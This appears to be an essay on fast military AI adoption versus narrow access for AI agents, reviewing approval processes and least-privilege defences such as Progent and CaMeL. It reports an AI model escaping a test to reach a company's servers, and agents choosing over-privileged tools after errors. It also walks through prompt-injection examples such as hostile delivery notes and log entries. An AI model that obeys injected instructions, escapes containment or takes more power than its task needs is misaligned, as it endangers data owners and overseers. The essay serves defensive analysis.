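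The evidence that faster adoption brings military advantage is mixed. *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military* (Steckler, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment paper, examines the war with Iran, among other cases. According to one official, image-recognition software raised the number of targets the military could process from fewer than 100 a day to 1,000, and adding Claude to the Maven targeting system raised it to 5,000. American forces struck more than 13,000 targets in the first 38 days. Steckler, a former army aviation officer, accepts that AI greatly increased the speed and scale of the strikes, but finds that this neither produced strategic success nor changed how America fights.

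Those strikes average about 340 targets a day, far below 5,000. The figures measure different things, since officers presumably reject many possible targets, but they suggest that processing was no longer the bottleneck.

An agent that speeds up one step helps less if the other steps stay slow. Steckler reports that pilots waited about five minutes for clearance to fire in Iraq in the early 2000s, and up to an hour in Afghanistan in the late 2010s. If an agent cut the analysis before each request from 30 minutes to one, the total time would fall by 83 per cent with a five-minute wait (from 35 minutes to six), but by only 32 per cent with an hour's wait (from 90 minutes to 61).

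The clearest gain in Steckler's paper comes from Ukraine, where, according to a study he cites, AI-assisted navigation raised the share of drones that reach their targets from roughly 10–20 per cent to 70–80 per cent. One Ukrainian company supplies guidance modules for $300 each. Quick adoption brought a large advantage here, but a guidance module steers one drone and doesn't need access to anyone's mailbox.

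Haste can also backfire. The Pentagon's Replicator programme was meant to deliver thousands of drones by August 2025 but delivered only hundreds. Most were a model that costs about $100,000 and had struggled against jamming in Ukraine, partly because of limited early testing. In 2024, during fighting with the Houthis in Yemen, the captain of an American warship delayed an AI software update because of doubts about using it in combat. Steckler concludes that trust will determine how widely the military uses AI, so he wants the Pentagon to modernise testing and oversight instead of eliminating them.

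He agrees with Hegseth about the urgency. He argues that in a war with China, forces would depend far more on what they had already built, tested and trained with than on what they could improvise. That is a good reason to start now. But none of his evidence compares agents with wide access to agents with narrow access, so it doesn't show which kind to start with.

### Which checks are only paperwork?

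Advocates of speed also complain that security checks delay software without stopping attackers. Hunt (2025), in *The Pentagon’s software approval process is broken. Here’s how to fix it*, considers the ATO process sound in principle but says that troops often wait months or years for software they badly need. According to CSET, Katie Arrington, then the Pentagon's acting chief information officer, called ATOs "stupid" and "archaic" in 2025 because they record the state of a system at one moment while its software changes with every patch.

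CSET searched public and internal government records and found no official figures for how long an ATO usually takes. The estimates below come from Kane and Chaudhry; a working group quoted by FedTech (2025); a cybersecurity firm whose internal survey CSET cites; and an official quoted by ExecutiveGov.

| What the estimate covers | Time | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| A first ATO under federal rules | 6 months to 3 years | FedTech |
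| The longest of one firm's 20 projects | 36 months | CSET |
| A single authorization | 12 to 18 months | Kane and Chaudhry |
| A Marine Corps official's approval of a package | Within 24 hours | ExecutiveGov |

All four may be accurate, because people measure from different starting points. According to CSET, programme managers count from the contract award, while the officials who grant ATOs count from the day they receive a complete package. A Marine Corps officer could therefore approve a package in one day after a contractor spent two years assembling it.

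Much of the delay has little to do with security. A programme manager may spend months finding an official with the authority to approve a system, because there is no public directory of such officials. In the firm's survey, more than half the projects lost time waiting for credentials or access to an online portal. Some assessors ask for documents about physical hardware for software that runs in the cloud. CSET calls the result "compliance theater". It also quotes a former intelligence officer who believed that civilians had died because fixes for known faults were waiting for approval, although CSET itself says only that this may have happened.

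Shared approvals can be both faster and safer. Software designed for a platform that the government has already approved can inherit more than 80 per cent of its required security controls, leaving the programme's engineers to deal with the rest. The people who run the platform can also fix a flaw once for every program on it. However, the engineers probably still have to decide which records an agent may open, since that depends on the agent's task.

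The Pentagon's risk process, introduced in September 2025, has no results yet. In a release, the Department of War promised officials a near real-time view of each system's cybersecurity risk. Eleven months later, CSET judged the process too new to assess and doubted that it would do much for new commercial software. Congress has ordered twice-yearly reports on ATO decisions, which may eventually provide the missing figures.

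The Army is trying to automate some of the checks. Project Gatekeeper lets a company submit its code to an isolated environment, where AI scans it for security problems before the company has a contract. The Army wants this to take minutes instead of months. One of the project's architects said the idea was "not to lessen the security requirements" (Lawrence, 2026, *Army to launch Project Gatekeeper*). The project went live on 23 October, and the Army plans to add frontier models to the testing (Mitchell, 2026, *As Project Gatekeeper goes live, Army plans integration with frontier AI models*).

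A scan like this might find a flaw in the depot agent's code, but it can't show whether the agent should run under the supply officer's login, because the vendor submits the code before anyone has made that choice. An ATO is supposed to cover such choices, since it assesses people, procedures and technology together for a specific mission.

CSET would go further than Gatekeeper. It wants an ATO from one service to be valid across the military for most systems that meet published minimum controls, with automated red teams attacking those systems continuously. A "no list" would exclude cases such as nuclear submarines. CSET also proposes an agent that would gather security assessments from across the government, so reviewers wouldn't have to request each one by hand. Even if the agent needed every permission it had, its information about the government's weaknesses would make it a very attractive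 target. CSET therefore advises testing it first on low-impact, unclassified systems and permanently keeping it away from nuclear command systems.

The complaint about paperwork is largely right, but it doesn't show that the Pentagon can safely drop the checks. The Defense Innovation Board, a Pentagon advisory body, proposed skipping advance approval and fining companies if something goes wrong. CSET rejects this because a fine can't undo a leak. In *CMMC Works. Now let's sharpen it*, Arrington (2026) still defends the Pentagon's cybersecurity certification for contractors and says this is not the moment to loosen it.

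### Do defenders need agents with wide access?

Attackers already use AI without asking permission. Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, argues that American rules therefore bind only one side. He is chief technology officer at Onebrief, which sells planning software to military commands, and he acknowledges his company's commercial interest in looser access rules.

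His main example is a break-in at Hugging Face, an American AI company, in July 2026. An OpenAI model had escaped from a test and reached the company's servers. Hugging Face's security team wanted to use AI to reconstruct the attack from a log of more than 17,000 events. But the log was full of attack commands and malicious code, and the safety controls on commercial AI services blocked the work because they couldn't distinguish the team from an attacker. The team instead ran a Chinese open-weight model on its own hardware and finished in hours what usually takes days.

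This is a strong argument for giving defenders capable models, but it does little to justify giving agents more data, because Hugging Face's staff already had the log and lacked only a model that would analyse it. Ondrejka wants named defenders to have "unfettered use", but he also wants the government to verify their identities and log everything they do, in a system with a defined scope. He concedes that an intruder with stolen credentials could misuse the same access.

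Lieutenant General Paul Stanton, who is responsible for defending the Pentagon's networks, said in September that the military had put off maintaining them for three decades, to its "potential peril", according to *Decades of delayed maintenance has left Pentagon networks in ‘potential peril’* (2026). Attackers can now use AI to chain together flaws that once seemed too minor to fix. Stanton said that previously unknown flaws had increased tenfold and that static defences would not work against AI.

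However, he told operators that they won't be "unleashing an agent" on his network if they don't know what it is doing. A small change to a network's settings could cut off the radio of an infantryman under fire. He suggested first testing agents' actions on a digital twin, a simulated copy of the network.

The Army's Project Griffin may be the best case for wide access. The pilot is for agents that would read sensor data from across the Army's networks and respond to attacks that move too fast for human analysts. An attacker might steal a password at one base, use it at a second and copy files from a third. Each event could look harmless on its own, and an agent with data from only one base would miss the connection. Brandon Pugh, the Army's principal cyber adviser, said that 15 technology companies had helped the Pentagon rehearse a scenario in which an adversary launches thousands of autonomous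 cyber attacks at once.

The Army also worries about attacks on its own agents. "If the adversaries attack our agents, now we're exposed," Wayne Sok, a product manager for its cyber defences, told an audience in August, according to *Army wants fast AI cybersecurity agents that won’t run up token costs* (2026). Attackers could reach these agents easily, because a defensive agent has to read records of what attackers do. If an intruder types an instruction into the username box of a login page, the system may record it with the failed login in the log that the agent reads.

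The Army has therefore asked industry for a complete audit trail, a "master kill switch" that halts pending actions within seconds, and an "undo" function. It also wants administrators to set how confident an agent must be before it acts. If agents disconnected 1,000 computers a day, each with an accurate confidence of 95 per cent, they would disconnect about 50 by mistake. The undo function could reconnect those computers, but it couldn't reverse any harm to a unit that lost its radio during a fight.

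Under the Army's plan, the agents would act only through existing security tools, such as Microsoft's Defender antivirus software. Designers could let such an agent read every sensor but give it only a few commands, with no permission to open personnel files or send email. Its access would be wide by most standards, but the agent would not be over-permissioned, because its task requires that access.

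### Does hoarding data cost more than leaking it?

Advocates also argue that restricting access to data can do harm. Hegseth's complaint about data hoarding rests on his claim, reported by Lopez, that two decades of operations have given the United States data that "no other military in the world can replicate". Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg made a similar complaint in the October memo that launched the AI classification pilot, blaming outdated procedures for wrong classifications and for "trapping vital data in stovepipes", according to DefenseScoop.

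Josh Wallin, a fellow at CNAS, largely agreed. He told DefenseScoop that over-classification can keep information from allies who need it to coordinate, and that most information is probably not sensitive enough for a wrong label to matter much. The failures before 11 September 2001 remain the best evidence that withholding information can lead to deaths, but they don't show how many people or programs needed to see each report.

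The pilot uses the Automated Classification Management Environment, a set of AI tools that the Air Force developed. If the pilot succeeds, the tools will become the single reference for the Pentagon's original classification decisions. Hundreds of officials now make those decisions with outdated software, and the Pentagon has a backlog of about 140 million paper pages.

If the system gave even 1 per cent of those pages too low a classification, it would expose 1.4 million pages. Officials might do worse, since the Air Force complains of high error rates and frequent over-classification. But their mistakes vary from one official to the next, while software may repeat the same mistake in every document of the same kind. Wallin also warned that an adversary could obtain wrongly labelled information from allies with weaker security, or combine declassified fragments to work out a secret.

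Lowering an excessive classification is different from widening an agent's access. If a road report never needed to be secret, a correct label would let the depot agent read it on the unclassified network at little risk. A report on submarine patrol locations would still be secret, and the agent still wouldn't need it. Correct labels would make narrow access easier to manage, because officers would have fewer files to guard and would know which ones.

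Some of the data that Hegseth wants to free would be of little use to an agent, and looser permissions can't supply data that was never recorded. An Army project manager whom Steckler quotes said in 2024 that the service's data was scattered and unlabelled. A navy official said that the fleet captures only tiny percentages of the data its warships produce.

### Should vendors make the models safe?

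Advocates can also argue that security is mainly the job of the companies that build the models. If a vendor trains a model to resist hostile instructions, every agent built on it benefits at once, and the Pentagon doesn't have to rewrite permissions for hundreds of thousands of agents. The vendor knows how it trained the model and can change the weights, which most military offices cannot do. Attack success rates have fallen sharply on recent models, which shows that vendors can make progress.

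Among officials, Emil Michael comes closest to this position. In June he said that AI companies "have a responsibility" to be careful about the "weaponization potential" of their models (Stassis, 2026, *AI companies have a responsibility to safeguard models against exploitation*). But he was talking about models such as Mythos that hackers could use as cyber weapons. A company could prevent that kind of misuse and still sell the Pentagon a model that obeys hostile instructions in a delivery note.

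The two kinds of protection can conflict. Controls that stop a model from helping hackers may also stop it from helping defenders, as the Hugging Face team found.

A vendor also can't choose an agent's permissions. Google can make Gemini less likely to follow a supplier's hidden request, but it can't know that the supply officer's agent needs only 200 of her 200,000 files. If Gemini follows such a request even once, the damage depends on which permissions the Pentagon gave the agent.

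The Pentagon takes a stricter view of responsibility in its own rules for AI-written software. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) reports that under an instruction in force since 8 September, developers "remain fully accountable" for the security of any code they produce with AI. It would be odd not to hold an office similarly responsible for what its agent can open.

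### Is speed against security a false choice?

Plumb and Horowitz call the choice between faster adoption and responsible use a "false dichotomy." They argue that the Pentagon already has human oversight and clear lines of accountability, so it can expand its use of AI without giving them up.

The September instruction on software is a good example of how this can work. It tells Pentagon offices to use AI to write and modernise software faster. But they must treat AI-generated code as unverified, test it as thoroughly as human-written code, and have a person approve any AI-generated change that affects security or safety. They must also record which models and major datasets they used. Staff may not paste the department's non-public code into unapproved AI tools.

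Advocates who believe that speed is compatible with security controls concede a good deal to the critics, because they can't then cite speed as the reason to let the depot agent inherit 200,000 files. Critics also have to concede that an agent with its own narrow login, a full log and a human check on risky actions is not reckless merely because the Pentagon deployed it in a month.

The choice is partly real, though, because checks take people's time. Suppose a software team makes ten security-critical changes a day and each takes half an hour to review, or five hours in total. If AI raises the number of changes to 100, the reviews take 50 hours a day, and the team needs six or seven reviewers instead of one. It could hire them, make fewer changes or check less carefully.

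Hegseth made this problem worse by cutting the staff of the independent test office. Steckler puts the cut at nearly three quarters, which is larger than Kane and Chaudhry reported. Advocates of fast adoption have good reason to oppose the cut, because a shortage of testers causes the delays that Hegseth complains about.

### Fast adoption without broad access

Suppose the Pentagon cuts the depot agent's approval time from twelve months to one. The brigade gains eleven months of forecasts whether the agent can open 200 records or 200,000 files. An attacker also gains eleven months to try to hijack the agent, but a successful attack could expose 1,000 times as many files if the agent has the wider access. The Pentagon can therefore decide how quickly to approve an agent separately from how much to let it open.

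Most of the advocates' arguments are about how quickly to approve AI. Hunt wants approvals to take less time, and Plumb and Horowitz want successful pilots to spread through the force. Even Ondrejka mainly wants better models for defenders. Hegseth's complaint about stranded data supports wider access, but it doesn't identify which agents need which files. Project Griffin provides a specific reason for an agent to read data from many systems, but the Army still wants tight control over what the agent can do.

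Advocates may treat the two decisions as one because the quickest way to deploy an agent is often to let it use a person's login. An office can give it a narrower login only if it has a system that can issue the agent its own identity and check what that identity may open. *DISA shops for modernized identity prototype to support shift to zero-trust security* (Mitchell, 2026) reports that in November 2026 the Defense Information Systems Agency, which Stanton also directs, was still looking for a company to build a prototype of a department-wide system for identities, credentials and access. The agency calls this the "critical first layer" of its planned defences. Until such a system works, an office with a deadline will be tempted to give the agent the supply officer's login, even if nobody there thinks it needs all her files.

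## How much speed does narrow access cost?

Wide access is worth its risk only if it lets an agent do work that it could not do, or could not do as quickly, with narrow access. In the invented example where wide access gave the United States 10 units of advantage a year, agents with narrow access might have delivered nine of those units anyway. Wide access would then add only one unit, and the largest extra yearly chance of a serious breach that it could justify would fall from 8.3 percentage points to 0.8. If agents with narrow access would have delivered only two units, wide access would add eight, the limit would be 6.7 points, and most of the case for wide access would still hold.

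Nobody has published a measurement of how much narrow access slows military agents. The nearest evidence comes from civilian cloud accounts and laboratory tests of agents doing office work.

### Permissions that nobody uses

Accounts usually hold far more permissions than they use. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, collect the best-known figures. Microsoft reported in 2023 that cloud identities, the accounts of people and programs, used only 1 per cent of the permissions they held. Koishybayev and colleagues examined 447,000 GitHub workflows in 2022 and found that 99.8 per cent had more access than they needed. (GitHub is a site where programmers store code, and a workflow is a script that builds or tests it automatically.)

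These figures show that people grant access carelessly, but they apply only partly to agents. Microsoft published its figure in a blog post about its own identity products. An account that uses 1 per cent of its permissions may also need some of the rest in an emergency. The GitHub figure shows how many workflows had excess access, but not how much excess each had. A workflow also does the same job every time, so its owner needs to remove the excess only once.

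An agent's surplus access depends on its task. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa describe a coding agent that connects to GitHub with a common type of broad credential. It can use about 40 tools, 16 of which can write, in every repository (project folder) its user can open. It needs only two read-only tools to summarise the open issues in one repository. The other 38 or so are surplus for that task, but it would need some of them to fix a failed build.

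### Do agents use more power than they need?

An agent with broad access might still use the weakest tool available, so that the extra access would matter only during an attack. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents do this, using 11 models and 544 simulated tasks. Each task came with three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could finish it. In one task, a user asks the agent to change an employee's manager. The agent can go through the normal personnel system, which checks and records the change, or write directly to the employee database. The ordinary tools sometimes returned a temporary error, such as a lost connection.

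Six of the 11 models used a powerful tool before trying all the ordinary ones in more than 30 per cent of tasks. The rate was 64.9 per cent for Qwen3-8B, a small open-weight model, and below 10 per cent for GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Errors made agents much quicker to switch to a powerful tool. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in 5 tasks, after trying one ordinary tool in 13, and after trying two in 35.

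Training models to refuse harmful requests did not reliably help. It lowered one small model's rate from 68.8 to 62.5 per cent and raised another's from 50.4 to 60.7 per cent. When Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B specifically to prefer weaker tools, its rate fell to 27.0 per cent, and it scored almost as well as before on tests of general knowledge and mathematics.

*Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler remedy on the same tasks. It added a label to each tool's description, such as "administer, cost 9/10", told the agent to follow least privilege, or did both. The table gives the results for the five larger models.

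| Model | Powerful tool too early: no help | Label | Instruction | Both | Tasks finished: no help → both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-397B | 38.4% | 19.1% | 9.9% | 2.9% | 96.0% → 90.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 18.6% | 5.7% | 5.0% | 0.9% | 66.7% → 82.0% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 18.0% | 5.5% | 3.9% | 1.7% | 92.8% → 87.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 5.7% | 2.4% | 1.5% | 0.0% | 66.9% → 68.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 1.5% | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.9% | 19.9% → 23.3% |

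With both remedies, two models finished about five fewer tasks in every hundred, and the other three finished more. Claude's scores were low because it usually tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors, then stopped and reported the problem. The test counts that as a failure, though a supply officer might well prefer an agent that stops to one that rewrites a database.

The label alone mostly delayed the use of powerful tools. Qwen3.5 would try all three ordinary tools once and then use a powerful one, even though a second attempt at an ordinary tool would have worked. With both remedies, the share of tasks it finished without any powerful tool rose from 18.8 to 51.1 per cent. Among the five larger models, GPT-5.2 did best, reaching 68.9 per cent with the instruction alone. It left the remaining tasks unfinished or finished them with powerful tools it did not need.

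These experiments can't show how often a narrow tool is enough in real work, because the researchers designed every task to be possible with one. They do show that an agent's good judgement is a poor substitute for limits on its permissions.

### Permissions that expire

A designer can instead grant permissions for one task and withdraw them afterwards. The agent starts with a small set of permissions and, when necessary, requests more from the service that issues credentials. The service checks the request against limits the owner set in advance, then issues a credential for named records and a fixed period. GitHub already offers a credential that lasts an hour and covers only chosen repositories. *SafeHarness* (2026) describes a version in which each tool's permission also expires after a set number of uses.

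Withdrawing access is easy to neglect. *CreepScope* (2026) treats this as separate from checking each action. A system could rightly approve every file the depot agent opens in March and still give it access to all of them in June.

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa propose giving the agent a budget that refills over time and deducting from it for extra access. Write access uses more of the budget than read access, and the deductions continue for as long as the agent holds the permission, so it has a reason to give the permission back. In their simulation, a user has 50 repositories and asks an agent to fix a failed build. The agent reads the code first, asks for write access only when it knows what is wrong, and returns the permission after six minutes. If it had asked for everything at the start, it would have held write access for 20 minutes.

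In a second simulated run, the agent reads a hostile comment containing instructions to collect the user's private code and publish it. The agent gets read access to eight private repositories before it reaches its limit. It cannot publish their contents because a fixed rule forbids any session that has handled both untrusted text and private data from writing in public. The user gets one message about 22 further repositories instead of 22 separate prompts. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa chose the numbers to illustrate the design, so the simulation is not evidence of how well the design would work.

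Better evidence exists for a crude version called a tool filter. Before the agent starts, a language model reads the task and removes every tool that looks irrelevant. Researchers often test such defences on *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of email, banking, travel and messaging tasks in which some of the data contains hostile instructions. The test records how many harmless tasks an agent completes and how many attacks succeed. *Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) recalculates the results for 76 tasks and GPT-4o, a 2024 model. With the filter, attacks succeeded 6.5 per cent of the time, and the agent completed no fewer harmless tasks than it did without any defence (69.7 per cent, compared with 67.1 per cent). A classifier that looked for hostile text allowed 7.9 per cent of attacks and reduced completed tasks by more than a third,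 to 42.1 per cent.

### Checking every tool call

A tool filter selects the agent's tools once, before the agent has read anything. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) adjusts that selection at each step, limiting which tools the agent can see. The method is meant to prevent agents from keeping permissions they don't need and from failing to use tools they do need.

*Progent* (Shi, He et al., 2025) also controls what the agent may put into each tool. Suppose a user asks an agent to carry out a to-do list that Alice has emailed. A language model turns the request into rules that at first let the agent only search for Alice's email. In that email, Alice asks for a summary of recent emails to be posted to the user's own Slack account. The model then proposes rules that add the necessary tools, and somebody has to approve them because they widen the agent's access. Once the agent has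 looked up the user's Slack name, the rules narrow automatically so that it can message only that user.

One of the emails contains a hostile instruction to forward the inbox to a stranger. If the agent tries to do so, ordinary software finds no rule that allows the agent to send email, blocks the call and returns the reason. The agent then finishes the summary. The attacker might also manipulate the model that writes the rules, but a separate program uses formal logic to compare the old and new rules, and it requests approval whenever the new ones allow more.

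With GPT-4o, Progent cut attack success on AgentDojo from 39.9 to 1.0 per cent, and on a second test from 70.3 to 3.9 per cent, while the agent completed about as many tasks as before. Shi and colleagues got these results with a simulated user who approved every request. When a careful person reviewed the requests, no attack on AgentDojo succeeded. Only 6 per cent of rule changes needed approval. Three kinds of attack designed to defeat Progent raised the success rate only slightly, but a larger effort, like the one that broke most of the defences Nasr and colleagues tested, might do better.

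The tool filter performed worse in Shi and colleagues' tests than the later recalculation suggests. It lost more completed tasks and let more attacks through, because it can only remove the email tool or allow email to anyone. The two evaluations used different versions of GPT-4o and different sets of tasks, so the filter's true effect on task completion is uncertain.

A poorly designed check can stop an agent from completing harmless tasks. In *CT0* (2026), which presents a model built for cybersecurity, one guard cut successful attacks from 16 to 4 out of 64, but it also cut completed harmless tasks from 23 to 13 out of 32. A second guard allowed only 2 attacks and still let the agent complete 22 tasks. An office whose restrictions block useful work should therefore try a better design before it gives up on restricting the agent.

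### Keeping untrusted text out of the plan

CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues designed in 2025, uses two models. The first receives the user's request and the tool descriptions, but never the documents, and writes a short program that fixes the steps in advance. The second reads the documents and extracts values, such as a delivery date, but cannot call any tool. Software runs the program and tracks where each value came from. A hostile delivery note could not add a step that emails the stock list to a supplier, though it could still supply a false date or push the program down a branch already in the plan.

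*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on teams of agents, using five models. Attacks succeeded 12.9 per cent of the time on average without CaMeL, and 0.2 per cent of the time with CaMeL inside each agent. Every remaining success exploited a gap in protection between agents. In one demonstration, a user asked for a summary of job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, and the applicant database contained a hostile instruction. The main agent pasted the summary into its message to a notification agent, which treated the whole message as orders from its user and also emailed the data to an outsider. No attack succeeded when agents had to pass such data through a separate channel.

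CaMeL has the clearest performance loss of these designs. In a separate test of multi-step professional tasks, it reduced the completion rate by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. The planning model has to write its program before it sees any data, so it fails when a tool returns something unexpected. The separate channel reduced the rate by less than one further point for the two strongest models.

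Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 1.5 per cent of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5, so at first the added protection seems too small to justify CaMeL's drawbacks for those two models. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the zero may reflect the particular attacks tested, since people who adapt their attacks have beaten every leading model. An office should probably accept the drawbacks for an agent that can move money or change a target list, but not for one that fills out travel forms.

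| Design | Attack success, without → with | Harmless tasks completed | Likely source of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool filter | 6.5% with the filter | 67.1% → 69.7% | One extra model call at the start |
| Progent | 39.9% → 1.0% | About the same | Rule updates, and approval for 6% of them |
| CaMeL in each agent | 12.9% → 0.2% | 21.6 points lower, in a separate test | Writing the plan, and redoing tasks that fail |

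The tests used different models and tasks, so the rows can't be used to rank the designs. They counted attacks and completed tasks but didn't measure time. The software checks probably add seconds, while human approval adds much more. If a task involves 20 rule changes and 6 per cent need approval, the agent asks for approval 1.2 times on average. That adds 36 seconds if the user answers each request in half a minute, and nearly five hours if each request goes to a security office that takes four hours to reply.

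### One supply task under broad and narrow access

Suppose the supply officer again asks which parts her brigade will run short of next month. Under broad access the agent uses her login, while under narrow access it uses its own, which opens 200 supply records and one draft report. In both cases the agent finds that brake pads are running low, looks for the cause, and reads the hostile delivery note.

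| Step | Broad access | Narrow access |
|---|---|---|
| The agent starts | 200,000 files and a mailbox within reach | 200 records within reach |
| It looks for the cause of the shortage | Opens the workshop logs | Asks for 300 workshop records, and the officer grants an hour of read access |
| It reads a note asking for the stock list by email | May send the list | Has to ask for permission to send email, and the officer refuses |
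| It finishes the report | Keeps all its access | Goes back to 200 records |
| Approvals requested | 0 | 2 |
| Most records within reach | 200,000 | 500 |

The narrow version takes about a minute more of the officer's time and cuts the number of records within reach by a factor of 400. If she approves the email request without reading it, the supplier could get at most 500 records. If she is away for the afternoon, the agent could still deliver its forecast and leave the cause of the shortage for later.

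The delay should also shrink with repetition. If the agent requests the workshop logs every month, she can add them to its starting set. Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa suggest that software should propose such additions and the owner should decide, since many reasonable additions could again leave the agent with too much access.

### Where narrow access costs more

The depot task suits narrow access because somebody can say beforehand roughly which records matter. Suppose a general asks instead whether anything in the 200,000 files explains why convoys keep arriving late. If the answer is in one file, and every file is equally likely to contain it, an agent limited to 200 files has a 0.1 per cent chance of finding it. Asking for permission file by file would be impractical. For this kind of work, the advocates of wide access are right, at least about read access.

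Designers would like a model to work out the right permissions for each task, but *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026) describes a study in which leading models left out permissions that a task needed and also granted unused or sensitive ones. Making the model stricter would make it grant fewer unnecessary permissions but leave out more of the necessary ones. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) questions whether a task always has one smallest set of permissions. An agent might find a supplier's phone number by reading all of one officer's mail, or by reading only the signature lines in everyone's. Neither set of permissions contains the other, so a person has to decide which is less dangerous. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* (2026) points out that errors in rules that people write by hand can also break legitimate work.

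People also get tired of approving things. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that users of its coding agent had approved 93 per cent of permission prompts, according to Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa. Someone who approves that many prompts may stop reading them, though the figure doesn't show that users were careless, since many of the requests were surely harmless. *Options, Not Clicks* (2026) gives the example of a user who, tired of prompts, clicks "always allow" for file searches in a sales folder. After that, a search started in that folder can reach into the user's home directory without another prompt.

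If 300,000 agents at the Pentagon each did one task a day and asked for approval 1.2 times per task, they would produce 360,000 requests a day. A central office that spent 30 seconds on each request would need 375 people working eight-hour days. The officers who set the tasks could approve the requests instead, which would take them 36 seconds per task, but they know less about security. Progent's results are encouraging here, because most of the protection survived even when the user approved every request.

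Narrow access is hardest to apply to an agent that operates a whole computer by looking at the screen and moving the mouse. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that Progent doesn't cover such agents. According to Christodorescu and colleagues, rules about clicks are of little use because the same click can open a report or delete it. For agents that work in a web browser, they describe a system that checks the requests the browser sends after each click, since those requests identify the page and the action. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL by having one model write a complete plan, with branches for different situations, while another reads the screenshots. The first model has to plan for whatever might appear on the screen without access to the screenshots. Old military software that can only be used through its screen would presumably be expensive to restrict this way, and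 an office might do better to build a proper connection to the data first.

None of the tests involved military work. AgentDojo covers offices, banking and travel. The 544 tasks of Yang and colleagues span eight fields, including government, health care and computer infrastructure, and infrastructure was among the fields where agents were most likely to use excessive power. Supply forecasting is similar enough to office work that the losses from narrow access would probably be small there too. Intelligence analysis and battle planning depend much more on unexpected connections, so the losses there could be far larger. The Pentagon could measure these losses by giving two copies of an agent the same hundred past tasks, one with an officer's login and the other with a narrower one, and comparing their answers, the time they took and the approvals they needed.
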